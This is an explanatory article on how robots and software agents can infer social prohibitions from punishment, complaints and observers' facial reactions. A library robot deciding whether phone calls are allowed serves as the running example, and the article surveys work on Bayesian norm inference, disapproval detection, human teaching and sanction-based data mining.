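# Learning What Is Forbidden from Punishment, Complaints and Observers' Reactions

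## What disapproval reveals that behaviour alone does not

Learning norms from disapproval means working out what a community forbids by watching how its members react when somebody does it. People rely on this when they enter a new country, school or workplace, because hardly anyone writes down the local rules. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) notes that signs are rare and that people may state rules aloud even less often. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore studied how newcomers learn prohibitions from reprimands, complaints and frowns, and how a machine could do the same.

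A robot on its first day in a university library has to find out whether phone calls are allowed in the reading room. It fetches books, and when one is missing, the quickest way to find it is to phone the stockroom over its loudspeaker. There are no signs about phones, so the robot, the learner in this example, has to infer the norm.

A norm is a rule that members of a community expect one another to follow and whose breach they consider open to criticism. "No phone calls in the reading room" is a norm if readers and staff hold each other to it. The descriptive norm is what most people do, such as never making calls in the reading room. The injunctive norm is a shared judgement of what people ought or ought not to do, such as readers' agreement that nobody should make calls there. A violation is an act, or a failure to act, that breaks a norm, such as answering a phone in the reading room.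 A sanction is any response that expresses disapproval of an act, from a frown to exclusion from the building. The enforcer delivers the sanction, and the target receives it.

A constraint limits how the robot may pursue its goal. If the norm against calls exists, the robot still has to find the missing book, but it has to drop every plan that includes a call from the reading room. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) models norms as constraints that everyone in a setting shares, whereas desires differ from person to person.

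Researchers disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of a norm. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people follow it and enough people demand it of each other. They deliberately leave out sanctions because a community might keep a norm without ever having to punish anyone. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) instead defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, widespread among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. Under this definition, a robot that has mapped the pattern of sanctions has found the norm itself, whereas under Malle and colleagues' definition it has found only evidence of the norm, and a norm that nobody breaks produces no such evidence. Malle and colleagues'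 definition is the safer assumption for a learner, because it leaves room for prohibitions that the robot has not yet seen anyone enforce.

### Why counting actions misleads

The robot can't learn what is forbidden just by counting how often readers do things. If it logged what they do for a week, then copied the common acts and avoided the rare ones, it would copy some acts that are forbidden and avoid some that are allowed.

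Speeding is a familiar example of a common act that people condemn. If most drivers on a road exceed the limit, a learner that only counted speeding cars would conclude that drivers there should speed, even though the same drivers may well think it wrong and the police may fine them for it. Malle and colleagues note that when norms are changing, people sometimes keep insisting on a standard that fewer and fewer of them meet. During exam week, for example, half the people in the reading room might whisper into their phones and still resent others for doing the same.

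The opposite error is to take a rare act for a forbidden one. Hardly anyone skips across the street, for example. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan, 2021) uses this example to separate two attitudes. An observer regards skipping only as unlikely, but may regard jaywalking as both unlikely and inappropriate. Counting pedestrians captures only how unlikely each act is. Similarly, if the robot hears no calls all morning, the readers may be obeying a rule, the signal may be bad, or they may have just come to read.

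Another reason prohibitions are harder to see than requirements, as Malle and colleagues explain, is that people who comply with a prohibition usually do nothing that others can observe. Anyone can see people queueing, but a phone left in a bag looks the same whether its owner is obeying a rule or has nobody to call.

Behaviour can still provide some evidence of a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it. In Malle and colleagues' account, queuing stands out as the norm because it is more uniform than the eating and because people do it even though everyone would rather be served at once. Similarly, a reader in the library who gathers up her things when her phone buzzes and hurries to the stairwell before answering has gone to trouble that mere habit would not explain. But the robot can use that clue only if it already has a fair idea of what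 she would have preferred to do.

### Habits and rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained what is missing from counts of behaviour in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He compared a group that habitually goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose rule is that men bare their heads in church. Most members of each group behave alike. That is enough for a habit, and nobody need mind if a member stays at home. Where there is a rule, people treat deviation as a fault and press the deviant to conform. They also accept the deviation as a good reason for criticism, and the person they criticise usually does too.

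Rules have what Hart called an internal aspect, meaning that at least some members of a group regard the behaviour as a standard for everyone in it. In his chess example, an outsider could record every move of the queen and never learn that the players have views about how everyone ought to move her. The players show those views when someone breaks the pattern. They criticise the move and demand that it be taken back, and the offender admits that the criticism is fair. A rule can have this internal aspect even if nobody feels strongly about it and a minority break and reject it.

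A learner can infer a good deal from an offender's admission of fault. If a robot sees a librarian point at the door and the person on the phone mouths "sorry" and leaves, two people have treated the call as a fault. If the caller looks baffled and the neighbouring readers take his side, the robot has learned more about that librarian than about what the library forbids.

Criticism is still not proof of a rule. The philosopher G. J. Warnock raised the best-known counterexample in 1971, which Kaplan retells with baseball. Fielders usually move closer to home plate when a weak batter is up, and players and fans criticise a fielder who doesn't, yet no rule requires it. Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green have replied that there is a rule, though not one of the rules of baseball, and Kaplan also thinks that Hart's theory survives. Either way, the learner has a practical problem, because people criticise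 folly as well as wrongdoing. In a plainer case from *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, people generally stand back from the kerb of a busy road, although no rule tells them to. A friend who shouts at someone for stepping too close is alarmed for them. Likewise, a reader who tells the robot "don't phone from here, you'll never get a signal" is correcting it without enforcing a rule.

### Sanctions and prices

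Monetary charges raise a separate difficulty. Many libraries charge for overdue books, and a newcomer could reasonably wonder whether the charge is a penalty for lateness or the price of extra days. The legal economist Robert Cooter's article *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) takes its title from this contrast. Living Economics, a teaching site, explains that a sanction punishes a forbidden act, while a price is what someone pays to do a permitted one. A borrower who is willing to pay may therefore keep the book longer if the charge is a price, but is still supposed to return it on time if the charge is a sanction.

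In a passage that *Punishment as Language* quotes, the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguishes punishment from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, by what punishment expresses. He calls punishment "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation". A learner cannot tell from the word "fine" alone which of the two it is seeing. According to course notes from Pomona College on Feinberg's theory, some fines do come with resentment, such as those for dangerous speeding or for parking in spaces meant for disabled people.

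*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, but some came late. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (under three dollars) for a delay of ten minutes or more. Late pick-ups at those six centres had averaged about 8 per centre a week. They rose to about 16 while the fine was in force and were about 19 after the centres dropped it in week 17. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine.

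Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. They had not known what a centre might do to persistent latecomers, and the fine gave them reason to think that a small charge was the worst penalty they would face. The second is that the fine changed the meaning of being late. Parents had been trying not to exploit a teacher's kindness, and now they saw themselves as buying extra childcare. The norm itself weakened only under the second explanation, since under the first lateness was as unwelcome as before and parents had just learned that the penalty was milder than they had feared. The effect may not be general. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine works this way, and when other researchers later presented the day-care scenario to survey respondents, a fine made them less inclined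 to be late.

The library robot therefore can't reliably tell from the amount of a charge whether an act is forbidden. It should look at what else happens when someone pays. When a reader pays for an overdue book, the charge is a price if the librarian thanks her and renews the loan, but the same charge is a sanction if the librarian also tells her that other people were waiting for the book.

### What each reaction leaves open

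Disapproval comes in several forms, and each leaves the learner with different gaps to fill.

| Reaction | In the library | What the robot still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | A librarian suspends a caller's card | Which act earned it, if he was also eating at the desk |
| Protest | "Do you mind?" from the next table | Whether the objection is to calls, to loud calls or to this caller |
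| Corrective speech | "Please take that outside" | How far the rule reaches: whispering, the corridor, staff phones |
| Complaint | A reader reports the call to the front desk | Whether the staff or anyone else agrees |
| Facial reaction | A reader frowns in the caller's direction | Whether the call caused the frown at all |
| Avoidance | A reader moves to another table | Whether she disapproves or just wants a quieter seat |

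Corrective speech is usually the most informative of these, since it names an act or at least a remedy, while avoidance is the least informative. Malle and colleagues suggest that a learner can also estimate how strongly a community demands something partly from how intensely people react to a breach. They found that English speakers largely agree on how to rank terms of prohibition, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden".

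The robot can also learn from disapproval aimed at someone else. Leibo and colleagues stress that a sanction informs everyone who sees it or hears about it. If a person tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the remark affects what the friend thinks a prime minister may do, even though it doesn't punish the prime minister, who will never hear it. Leibo and colleagues also count approval as a sanction. Approval helps less with prohibitions, because people seldom praise each other for refraining from something, such as making phone calls in a library.

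### Weighing a reprimand

Since every one of these signals is ambiguous, the learner needs a way to say how much a given signal should move it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does this. Call the candidate rule, "phone calls are forbidden in the reading room", the norm hypothesis. In odds form the rule is:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

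The odds are the probability that the norm holds divided by the probability that it does not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the norm holds divided by its probability if the norm does not hold. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The numbers in this example are invented. The robot starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the norm holds. In its first hour, a reader takes a call. Suppose the chance of hearing a call in any given hour is 5% if the norm holds and 20% if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.20, or one quarter, so the odds fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Then a librarian asks the caller to go outside. Suppose that happens after 30% of calls if the norm holds, since staff miss some and let others pass, and after 2% if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, so the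 odds rise to 15 to 4, a probability of about 79%.

By contrast, an hour in which nobody phones has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, about 1.2, which would have raised the robot's confidence that there is a rule only from 50% to 54%. If readers wouldn't want to phone from that room even without a rule, a quiet hour is about equally probable with or without one. The ratio is then close to 1, and observing more quiet hours hardly helps.

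The 2% is the rate of non-normative punishment, meaning punishment that does not respond to a violation of any shared norm, as when a librarian scolds people out of spite or personal taste. If that rate rises to 25%, the likelihood ratio drops from 15 to 1.2, and the reprimand becomes about as informative as the quiet hour. The 30% is the enforcement rate, the probability that someone both notices a violation and sanctions it. A full model also has to include the calls that draw no response, which provide little evidence where enforcement is rare.

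People's judgements move in the same directions. Tan and Ong showed 200 American adults short illustrated stories, including one about a pedestrian who drops paper on the street. Participants thought a norm against littering was less likely after the pedestrian littered, but their confidence rose again if a bystander asked the pedestrian to pick the paper up. Their judgements followed the same pattern in a second story, about a diner who leaves a tray on the table. In the littering story, a model that used both norms and personal desires matched participants' judgements closely (a correlation of 0.93), while a model with norms alone did much worse (0.46). So people seem to consider what the actor and the bystander want for themselves as well as what the rule might be. However, many participants were sure of the norm before the story began, so the experiment is better evidence about how people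 revise their confidence in a familiar rule than about how they discover an unknown one.

To get from a signal to a constraint, the robot has to complete several steps, any of which can fail. It has to notice the librarian's gesture, recognise it as disapproval, and identify the act that provoked it, which was the call rather than the coffee cup. It then has to judge whether the librarian was enforcing a shared standard, giving advice, charging a price or venting a private annoyance, and multiply its odds that a rule exists by a ratio that reflects the answer. Next it has to decide how far the rule extends. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene, so a reprimand in the reading room is weak evidence about the café downstairs. Finally, once the norm is probable enough, or a mistake would be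 serious enough, the robot removes calls from the plans it may consider in that room and goes to look for the missing book instead.

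## How robots detect disapproval and how people reprimand them

The library robot must notice a librarian's disapproval before it can use it as evidence. Some disapproval comes as a plain instruction, but much of it is a frown or a sigh from someone who isn't trying to teach. Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied these unprompted reactions mainly to help robots notice their own mistakes, such as dropping a cup. Other researchers have asked volunteers to teach a robot and observed how they did it.

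### From a face to an estimate

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses video of a person's reactions to judge what that person was watching. A camera films the observer at 30 images a second. For each image, the program OpenFace estimates which facial muscles are active, such as those that lower the brows, and which way the head is pointing. The system subtracts the head's average position, so that somebody who always sits with her head tilted does not seem to be reacting. It also measures how fast the head moves back and forth, to help detect nods and shakes. It then merges neighbouring images into short blocks and keeps the highest value of each measurement, so that a brief frown still shows up. Finally, a neural network uses a series of these blocks to estimate the probability of each kind of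 event that might have caused the reaction.

A system that detects disapproval from voice or posture would start from different measurements, such as pitch or shoulder angle, but the later steps could stay much the same.

To train the network, researchers need examples in which they already know what the observer was reacting to and whether she liked it. To get such examples, Cui and colleagues had 17 people, most of them computer science students, watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid, and tied each person's pay to the taxi's earnings. The taxi made $6 for each passenger it picked up and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers told participants only that the study was recording their reactions, and did not ask them to teach the taxi. The researchers labeled each event with the amount the taxi had just won or lost.

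The network did better than chance at telling good objects from bad ones for the observer, using only the observers' faces. Cui and colleagues then ran a live trial with ten new observers. The taxi started with no information about what any object was worth and updated its estimates with Bayes' rule as the observers reacted. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi that drove at random.

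Fourteen of the original participants also watched a physical robot arm use preprogrammed movements to sort drinks cans from other objects. When Cui and colleagues pooled everyone's reactions, the network's ranking of the arm's eight performances had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. So some of what the network had learned from the taxi task carried over to a different one, at least for people whose faces it had been trained on.

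People also find it hard to interpret facial reactions. Six of the researchers tried to rank the taxi's three objects by watching participants' faces while coloured masks hid what each object was. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.21 with the correct one, and only one researcher clearly did better than guessing.

Observers' frowns tended to go with losses and their nods with gains, but smiles were common and went with neither in particular. Observers also reacted in much the same way to losing $1 as to losing $5, so a robot may have trouble telling from a reader's expression how strongly the library objects to phone calls. Most reactions began between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Some came early because observers could often see a crash coming.

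Nobody in this experiment broke a norm. The network learned to recognise when participants had just lost money or were about to, which was usually the case when they frowned.

### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

Most people around a library robot have no stake in whether it finds the book. Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) studied such bystanders in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, using videos instead of a live robot. Fifty-four people watched up to 46 short videos at their own computers while their webcams recorded 2,452 reactions in total. Forty of the videos showed a person or a robot failing at something, and six showed a task going well.

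It isn't obvious which images in such a recording show a reaction, so Bremers and colleagues trained the same small network on three sets of labels. For the first set, two researchers marked by eye when each person reacted in recordings of 12 participants. The second set counted every image as a reaction if the video contained a failure and as neutral if it did not. The third counted images from before the moment of failure as neutral and images from after it as reactions. Precision, the share of alarms that were right, was about 96%, 95% and 90% respectively.

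However, the network had trained on other images of the same people. When Bremers and colleagues tested it on people who were not in the training images, the versions with hand-made labels and with failure-time labels did no better than a coin toss. The version with labels for whole videos averaged 64%.

Later work has narrowed this gap only a little. In *Why the face?* (2025), Parreira, Bremers and colleagues used infrared cameras on a neckband to film 25 participants' faces from below as they watched videos in a laboratory. Ten videos showed human failures, ten showed robot failures and ten showed no failure. Their system was 65.8% accurate on people new to it, compared with 60.6% for a system that used OpenFace and an ordinary camera. About 58% of the images were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored nearly as well.

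Accuracy rose to 84.7% when Parreira and colleagues trained the system on a random 5% of one person's data and tested it on the rest. This is encouraging for a household robot with one owner, although the test data came from the same session as the training data, and some of it probably from the same few seconds. A robot in a reading room would mostly encounter strangers, for whom these detectors are least accurate.

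Newer datasets come closer to real encounters. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) asked researchers to detect a robot's errors in conversation, across two kinds of robot and five task settings. *RFM-HRI* (2026) covers people's reactions when a medical robot fails while fetching items. It points out that getting equipment in a hurry is very different from planning a trip or holding a debate, as people did in the conversation dataset.

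*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that uses brain signals instead of facial expressions. It converts an observer's signals into a running score for a simulated robot arm, which has to move objects around obstacles. The arm learned about as well from this score as from a detailed one that engineers had written by hand. But readers in a library won't be wearing brain sensors, and this study also looked at performance on a task.

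### Why most alarms are false

Even if a detector worked well on strangers, most of its alarms in a quiet library would be false, because disapproval is rare there. Suppose 1% of moments contain disapproval, and the detector catches 90% of those but raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 moments, it would catch 90 of the 100 that contain disapproval and raise 495 false alarms in the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct.

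High precision in a video experiment doesn't carry over to a library, because disapproval is much rarer there. When Bremers and colleagues labelled whole videos, 54% of the images they used counted as reactions. If a network classified 95% of each kind of image correctly, about 95% of its alarms on those images would be correct. In a library where 1% of moments contain disapproval, about 16% of the same network's alarms would be correct.

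Some improvements help much more than others:

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The detector catches all disapproval instead of 90% | 17% |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 1% | 48% |
| The robot uses the detector only at times when 10% of moments contain disapproval | 67% |
| The robot waits until two people trigger the detector at once | 77% |

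Catching more of the disapproval makes almost no difference, because nearly all of the false alarms come from the 99% of moments in which nobody disapproves. Reducing false alarms helps more, as does consulting the detector only when there is something to disapprove of, such as a ringing phone. The last row assumes that both people disapprove at the same moments and that the detector's mistakes about them are unrelated. The mistakes would be related if, for example, a slamming door startled two readers and the detector took both reactions for disapproval.

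False alarms also weaken the evidence for a rule. In the phone-call example, a librarian's request to go outside had a likelihood ratio of 15. Suppose that people show disapproval as often as before (after 30% of calls if the norm holds and 2% if it does not), but the robot has only the detector's alarm as evidence. It should then expect an alarm after 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5% of calls if the norm holds, and after 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% if it does not. The likelihood ratio drops to about 4.6, and an alarm leaves the robot 53% sure of the rule instead of 79%.

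### Surprise, confusion and amusement

This calculation treats false alarms as random. In practice, many occur because people who are surprised, puzzled or amused can look very much like people who disapprove.

The best evidence comes from *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which studied a coffee-making robot arm that took orders from passers-by in a university hallway for about three weeks. The researchers analysed 39 visits by 49 people, during which the robot made 43 errors. They had programmed some of these, such as failing to put a cup under the machine, and others were accidents. In the recordings, people visibly or audibly reacted to all but one of the errors.

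But people also reacted to things other than errors. Participants smiled in response to 60% of the errors, and in 62% of the visits they also smiled at some point when there was no error. For laughter the figures were 35% and 33%. The two percentages cover different lengths of time, because visits lasted more than five minutes on average, so a smile may still be more likely at any given second during an error. Even so, a robot that took every smile for a complaint would have been wrong at least once in most visits. Grimaces were a much more reliable sign, because participants grimaced only at errors. But only 21% of errors produced a grimace, so a robot could learn very little from not seeing one.

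Amusement makes disapproval especially hard to detect because it varies so much between people. Bremers and colleagues saw some participants laugh at failures that worried others. Confusion is also hard to distinguish from disapproval, since someone who frowns at the robot may only be trying to work out what it is doing.

The most serious problem is that people react to surprise, even when the robot has done something right. Stiber and colleagues define a robot error as a mismatch between what the user expects and what the robot does, and in their account people react to that mismatch. Seven of their visitors came back for more coffee, and three of them, who had seen the robot fail before, reacted visibly when it succeeded. One said, "oh it worked this time."

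A robot that learns from startled faces will therefore again mistake rare acts for forbidden ones. It will also miss forbidden acts that readers have stopped reacting to, such as the fifth whispered phone call of the morning.

Stiber and colleagues suggest that a robot should also consider where people are looking and what else is going on, and give more weight to a reaction that several people share. Comments help too, but people working alone make fewer of them. Groups using the coffee robot said something informative about 96% of its errors, such as what had caused them, while people on their own did so for only 15%. Groups also chatted far more about other things. Readers who work alone and in silence will rarely comment.

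Timing is another difficulty outside the laboratory. People at the coffee robot took 19 seconds on average to react to an error, with wide variation, and somebody was using a phone in 38% of visits. People who watched the simulated taxi had nothing else to look at and mostly reacted within four seconds.

### When people teach a robot norms

Library staff responsible for the robot can tell it directly what it has done wrong. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) propose first asking members of a community what its norms are. A program then suggests actions for various situations, and people give it feedback before a physical robot starts work.

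The feedback matters most for prohibitions, because people are worse at listing them. Malle, Rosen and their co-authors showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, including a library, and gave them a minute per picture to list either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. People listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than requirements per scene, and they agreed less about them. A robot with only such a list might well make phone calls in the library until somebody stopped it. But the prohibitions applied more widely. Of the 80 most common prohibitions, 37 each belonged to only one scene, compared with 70 of the 80 most common requirements. A prohibition learned in a library is therefore somewhat better evidence about the rules in a café than a requirement would be.

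In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), the psychologists Vivienne Bihe Chi and Bertram Malle had participants teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. The robot proposed actions, and participants could either tell it what to do or evaluate its proposals. Of the participants, 89.5% used both methods. They switched between them according to how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much it seemed to have learned. Chi and Malle's conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), adds that the choice also depends on how much people have come to trust the robot.

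How people reprimand a robot therefore depends partly on how well it has been doing. The same phone call might get only a "no" on one day and an explanation on another. A separate user study, *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), found that people spent longer teaching robots that made errors and gave them more detailed feedback on particular parts of a movement.

In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) tested the reverse effect, whether teaching a robot interactively changes how much people trust it. They report that it can restore and build trust even when the robot learns imperfectly. This is useful for a robot that depends on reprimands, since people may not bother to correct a machine they have given up on.

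### Learning from instruction and evaluation together

If most teachers mix the two methods, a robot needs a way to learn from both. In 2022, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, including Chi and Malle, presented an algorithm for this in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it a high total of numerical rewards. Here the robot starts without knowing the rewards and has to infer them from its teacher.

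The robot moves around a grid of 50 coloured cells. One colour marks the goal and others mark prohibited rooms. It learns as follows:

1. The robot keeps an estimate of how good or bad it is to enter a cell of each colour.
2. From these estimates it works out how valuable each possible move is in the long run, and converts the values into probabilities. Better moves get higher probabilities. The probability of making move *a* from position *s* is written π(*a* | *s*).
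3. If the teacher instructs it to make move *a*, the robot adjusts its colour estimates so as to increase log π(*a* | *s*). The move that the teacher named becomes more probable.
4. If the teacher instead gives a score *f* to the move *a* that the robot has just made, the robot adjusts its estimates so as to increase *f* × log π(*a* | *s*). A positive score makes the move more probable and a negative score makes it less probable. A larger score has a larger effect.

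Because the estimates are per colour, a reprimand for entering one prohibited cell also makes the robot less willing to enter other cells of the same colour.

The library example shows how the two kinds of feedback differ. Suppose the robot, looking for its missing book, has a probability of 0.5 of phoning the stockroom, 0.3 of walking there and 0.2 of waiting for a librarian. The instruction "Walk to the stockroom" directly raises the probability of walking. A score of −2 for phoning lowers that action's probability, but the robot can't tell from it whether to walk or wait. A reprimand, like a prohibition, rules something out and leaves the robot to choose among the remaining options.

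Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated teachers rather than people, counting how often the robot entered prohibited cells and how often it reached the goal. The results depended heavily on how the teacher scored moves. When one simulated teacher scored each move by the long-run prospects of the robot's current habits, robots that gave weight to distant rewards reached the goal but often broke the norms, while short-sighted robots kept the norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues attributed this to the robot having treated each score as feedback on its latest move, when the teacher was judging its whole way of behaving.

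Another simulated teacher judged only the latest move and gave an extra penalty for an immediate violation. With this teacher, robots that gave weight to distant rewards learned to reach the goal with few violations. Adding instruction to the evaluation also worked well. Robots tended to commit fewer violations with more instruction and to reach the goal more often with more evaluation. The best compromise was about 70% instruction and 30% evaluation, though the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

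The group's follow-up, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), let teachers comment on which rooms were acceptable instead of on each step through a room. With this feedback, the robot learned faster and performed better. In the library example, a person would tell the robot "not in the reading room" instead of saying "no" at every desk.

These experiments tested norms only in a thin sense, because the simulated teacher, rather than a community, determined which rooms were off limits. As Malle, Rosen and their co-authors had warned in 2020, an ordinary reward function does not distinguish a social norm from a personal preference. It also allows other goals to outweigh a prohibition. If a forbidden room is recorded as a large negative number, the robot may still enter it to reach a sufficiently valuable goal on the other side, whereas a constraint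 would rule this out. Hsiung and colleagues also left the problem of what a robot should do when its teachers disagree for future work.

### Why human feedback is not ordinary reward

A simpler approach is to give people a button for reward and punishment and feed whatever they press into a standard learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether people give this kind of feedback the way the algorithm assumes. Eighteen participants trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. They could send her a score between −1 and +1 at any time by moving the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the score was about it. The experiment tested task learning and did not involve social norms.

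Sophie learned by a standard method called Q-learning, which keeps a value for every action in every situation. After each action it updates the value like this:

**new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best value available next − old value)**

This formula always applies the reward to what the robot has just done, but many participants used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 gave rewards for an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf, which could make sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. Suppose all values start at 0 and Sophie has just turned to face the shelf when her trainer clicks on the bowl and sends +1. The formula raises the value of turning to 0.3 and leaves the value of picking up the bowl at 0.

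With reprimands, this mistake could teach the robot to avoid something harmless. Suppose the library robot parks quietly beside a desk and starts to raise its loudspeaker. A librarian notices and says "no" before it finishes. If the robot treats that as a reward of −1 for its last completed action, it learns not to park beside desks.

The participants also gave far more praise than criticism. On average, 69.8% of their scores were positive, and most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, or may have stopped criticising because she didn't visibly respond. Either would be a problem for a robot that learns prohibitions, because people are reluctant to give the criticism it needs most. The robot must also interpret a teacher's silence, which is harder.

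People also changed how they taught as training progressed. They gave more scores per action, apparently because they had begun to see that the scores worked. The algorithm ignored which object people clicked on, and many stopped clicking on particular objects once they noticed that this had no effect. An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed property of the environment can't account for these changes. Still, 17 of the 18 participants taught Sophie the task, although the algorithm discarded much of what they were trying to tell her by treating their messages as ordinary reward.

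Scores are also hard to compare between teachers. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people watch a physical robot play Set, a game in which players look for three cards that fit together under certain rules. Everyone saw the robot make the same mistakes and scored each attempt from 1 to 10. Some gave credit for each correct card, others for each rule that the chosen cards satisfied, and 20 of the 36 did both. The researchers then used each person's way of scoring to train a model in simulation, and some sensible ways produced much better learners than others. Participants' familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference. These were task errors again, but a supervisor's "4 out of 10" for a phone call would be just as hard to interpret without knowing how she scores other things.

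The underlying difficulty is that people often mean a punishment as a message. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) formalised this possibility by contrasting learners who try to maximise rewards with learners who read feedback as a comment on the action. Words can make the message clearer. In a thesis, Tarakli (2026) proposes ECLAIR, a framework that lets a robot interpret the varied remarks children make while teaching it.

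The robot can also show people how it has interpreted their disapproval. Thomaz and colleagues proposed that Sophie should respond to negative feedback by undoing her last action, where possible, so that people could see that the feedback had registered. If the library robot hung up as soon as a librarian said "no", she would know that it had heard her and had linked her objection to the call. If she had been objecting to where it was parked, she could correct it.

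## From one reprimand to the rule behind it

Once the library robot has recognised a reprimand, it still has to work out which act provoked it and how far the prohibition extends. Suppose a reader unwraps a sandwich and answers his phone, and a librarian says "stop". She might be objecting to the eating or to the call. If it is the call, the rule might cover calls in this room, calls anywhere in the building, or all talking.

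The robot needs different evidence for each of these problems. Seeing whether someone who makes a call without eating a sandwich is also reprimanded would help it identify the forbidden act. To find out how far the prohibition extends, it needs to know whether people are reprimanded for phoning in the corridor or chatting at their desks.

### Searching the moments before a sanction

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2009), in *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, describe a way for a software agent to find the offending act by data mining, which means searching records for patterns that recur. They developed it further in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013). Their example is a virtual park where agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few agents shout or shake their heads at litterers. A newcomer doesn't know the rule, but the researchers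 assume that it can recognise a shout or a shaken head as a sanction. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It records what the agents around it do and keeps a limited history, such as the last 20 time steps.
2. Whenever one agent sanctions another, it cuts out the last few things the target did, for example the last three. This is the window.
3. It counts how many of the windows contain each act and each sequence of acts.
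4. It keeps every act or sequence that appears in at least a chosen share of the windows. These are its candidate norms.
5. It asks a nearby agent whether each candidate really is a norm, and adopts the ones that the other agent confirms.

The newcomer considers repeated acts as well as single ones, because a community might tolerate dropping one piece of litter but punish dropping two. To save effort, it builds longer sequences only from shorter ones that have already passed the threshold.

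In the worked example, the newcomer has seen ten sanctions and looks at the three acts before each.

| Candidate | Share of the ten windows |
|---|---|
| Eating | 100% |
| Littering | 100% |
| Moving | 40% |
| Eating, then littering | 100% |
| Littering, then eating | 50% |
| Eating, littering, then eating again | 30% |

With a threshold of 50%, four candidates remain. Even a threshold of 100% leaves three: eating, littering and the sequence of the two. The newcomer can't separate them by counting, since every agent that got shouted at had both eaten and littered. So it asks a neighbour whether eating is forbidden, hears that it is not, and then asks about littering.

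The 2009 version also considered how soon the sanction followed each act. Littering came immediately before five of the ten sanctions, eating before three and moving before two. This timing correctly points to littering, but only if punishers react promptly. If they regularly took a moment to react, the last act before the sanction would usually be moving away.

A bigger weakness is that the newcomer examines only the windows that end in a sanction. In the 2009 simulation, even the litterers dropped rubbish after only about half of their meals. Where agents punished only littering, a newcomer that also examined the meals without littering would have noticed that no shouts followed them, and could have ruled out a ban on eating without asking anyone. Probabilistic methods that score sanctioned and unsanctioned acts together use this evidence.

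Asking other agents worked well in a simulated park with 100 agents, four of which punished litterers. When agents could check their candidate norms only with a punisher, all of them had identified the norm by step 91. When they could ask any agent that had already adopted the norm, they needed only seven steps. However, the four punishers were acting on a personal conviction, and the other agents repeated what the punishers had confirmed. The experiment therefore shows that agents can use the method to learn what attracts punishment, but it is weaker evidence that they can use it to learn what a community thinks.

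Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that a neighbour might also lie. They suggest that an agent could instead perform the act it suspects is forbidden to see what happens. The library robot could make a call and wait for someone to object, but the call itself would disturb readers.

### When the offence is a missing act

An obligation, such as tipping a waiter, is harder to discover in this way. When somebody breaks a prohibition, the record of what they did includes the forbidden act. But if a waiter shouts at a customer for not tipping, the record includes only ordering, eating, paying and getting up to leave, none of which is an offence. The customer also failed to do countless other things, so it is hard to tell which omission the waiter objected to.

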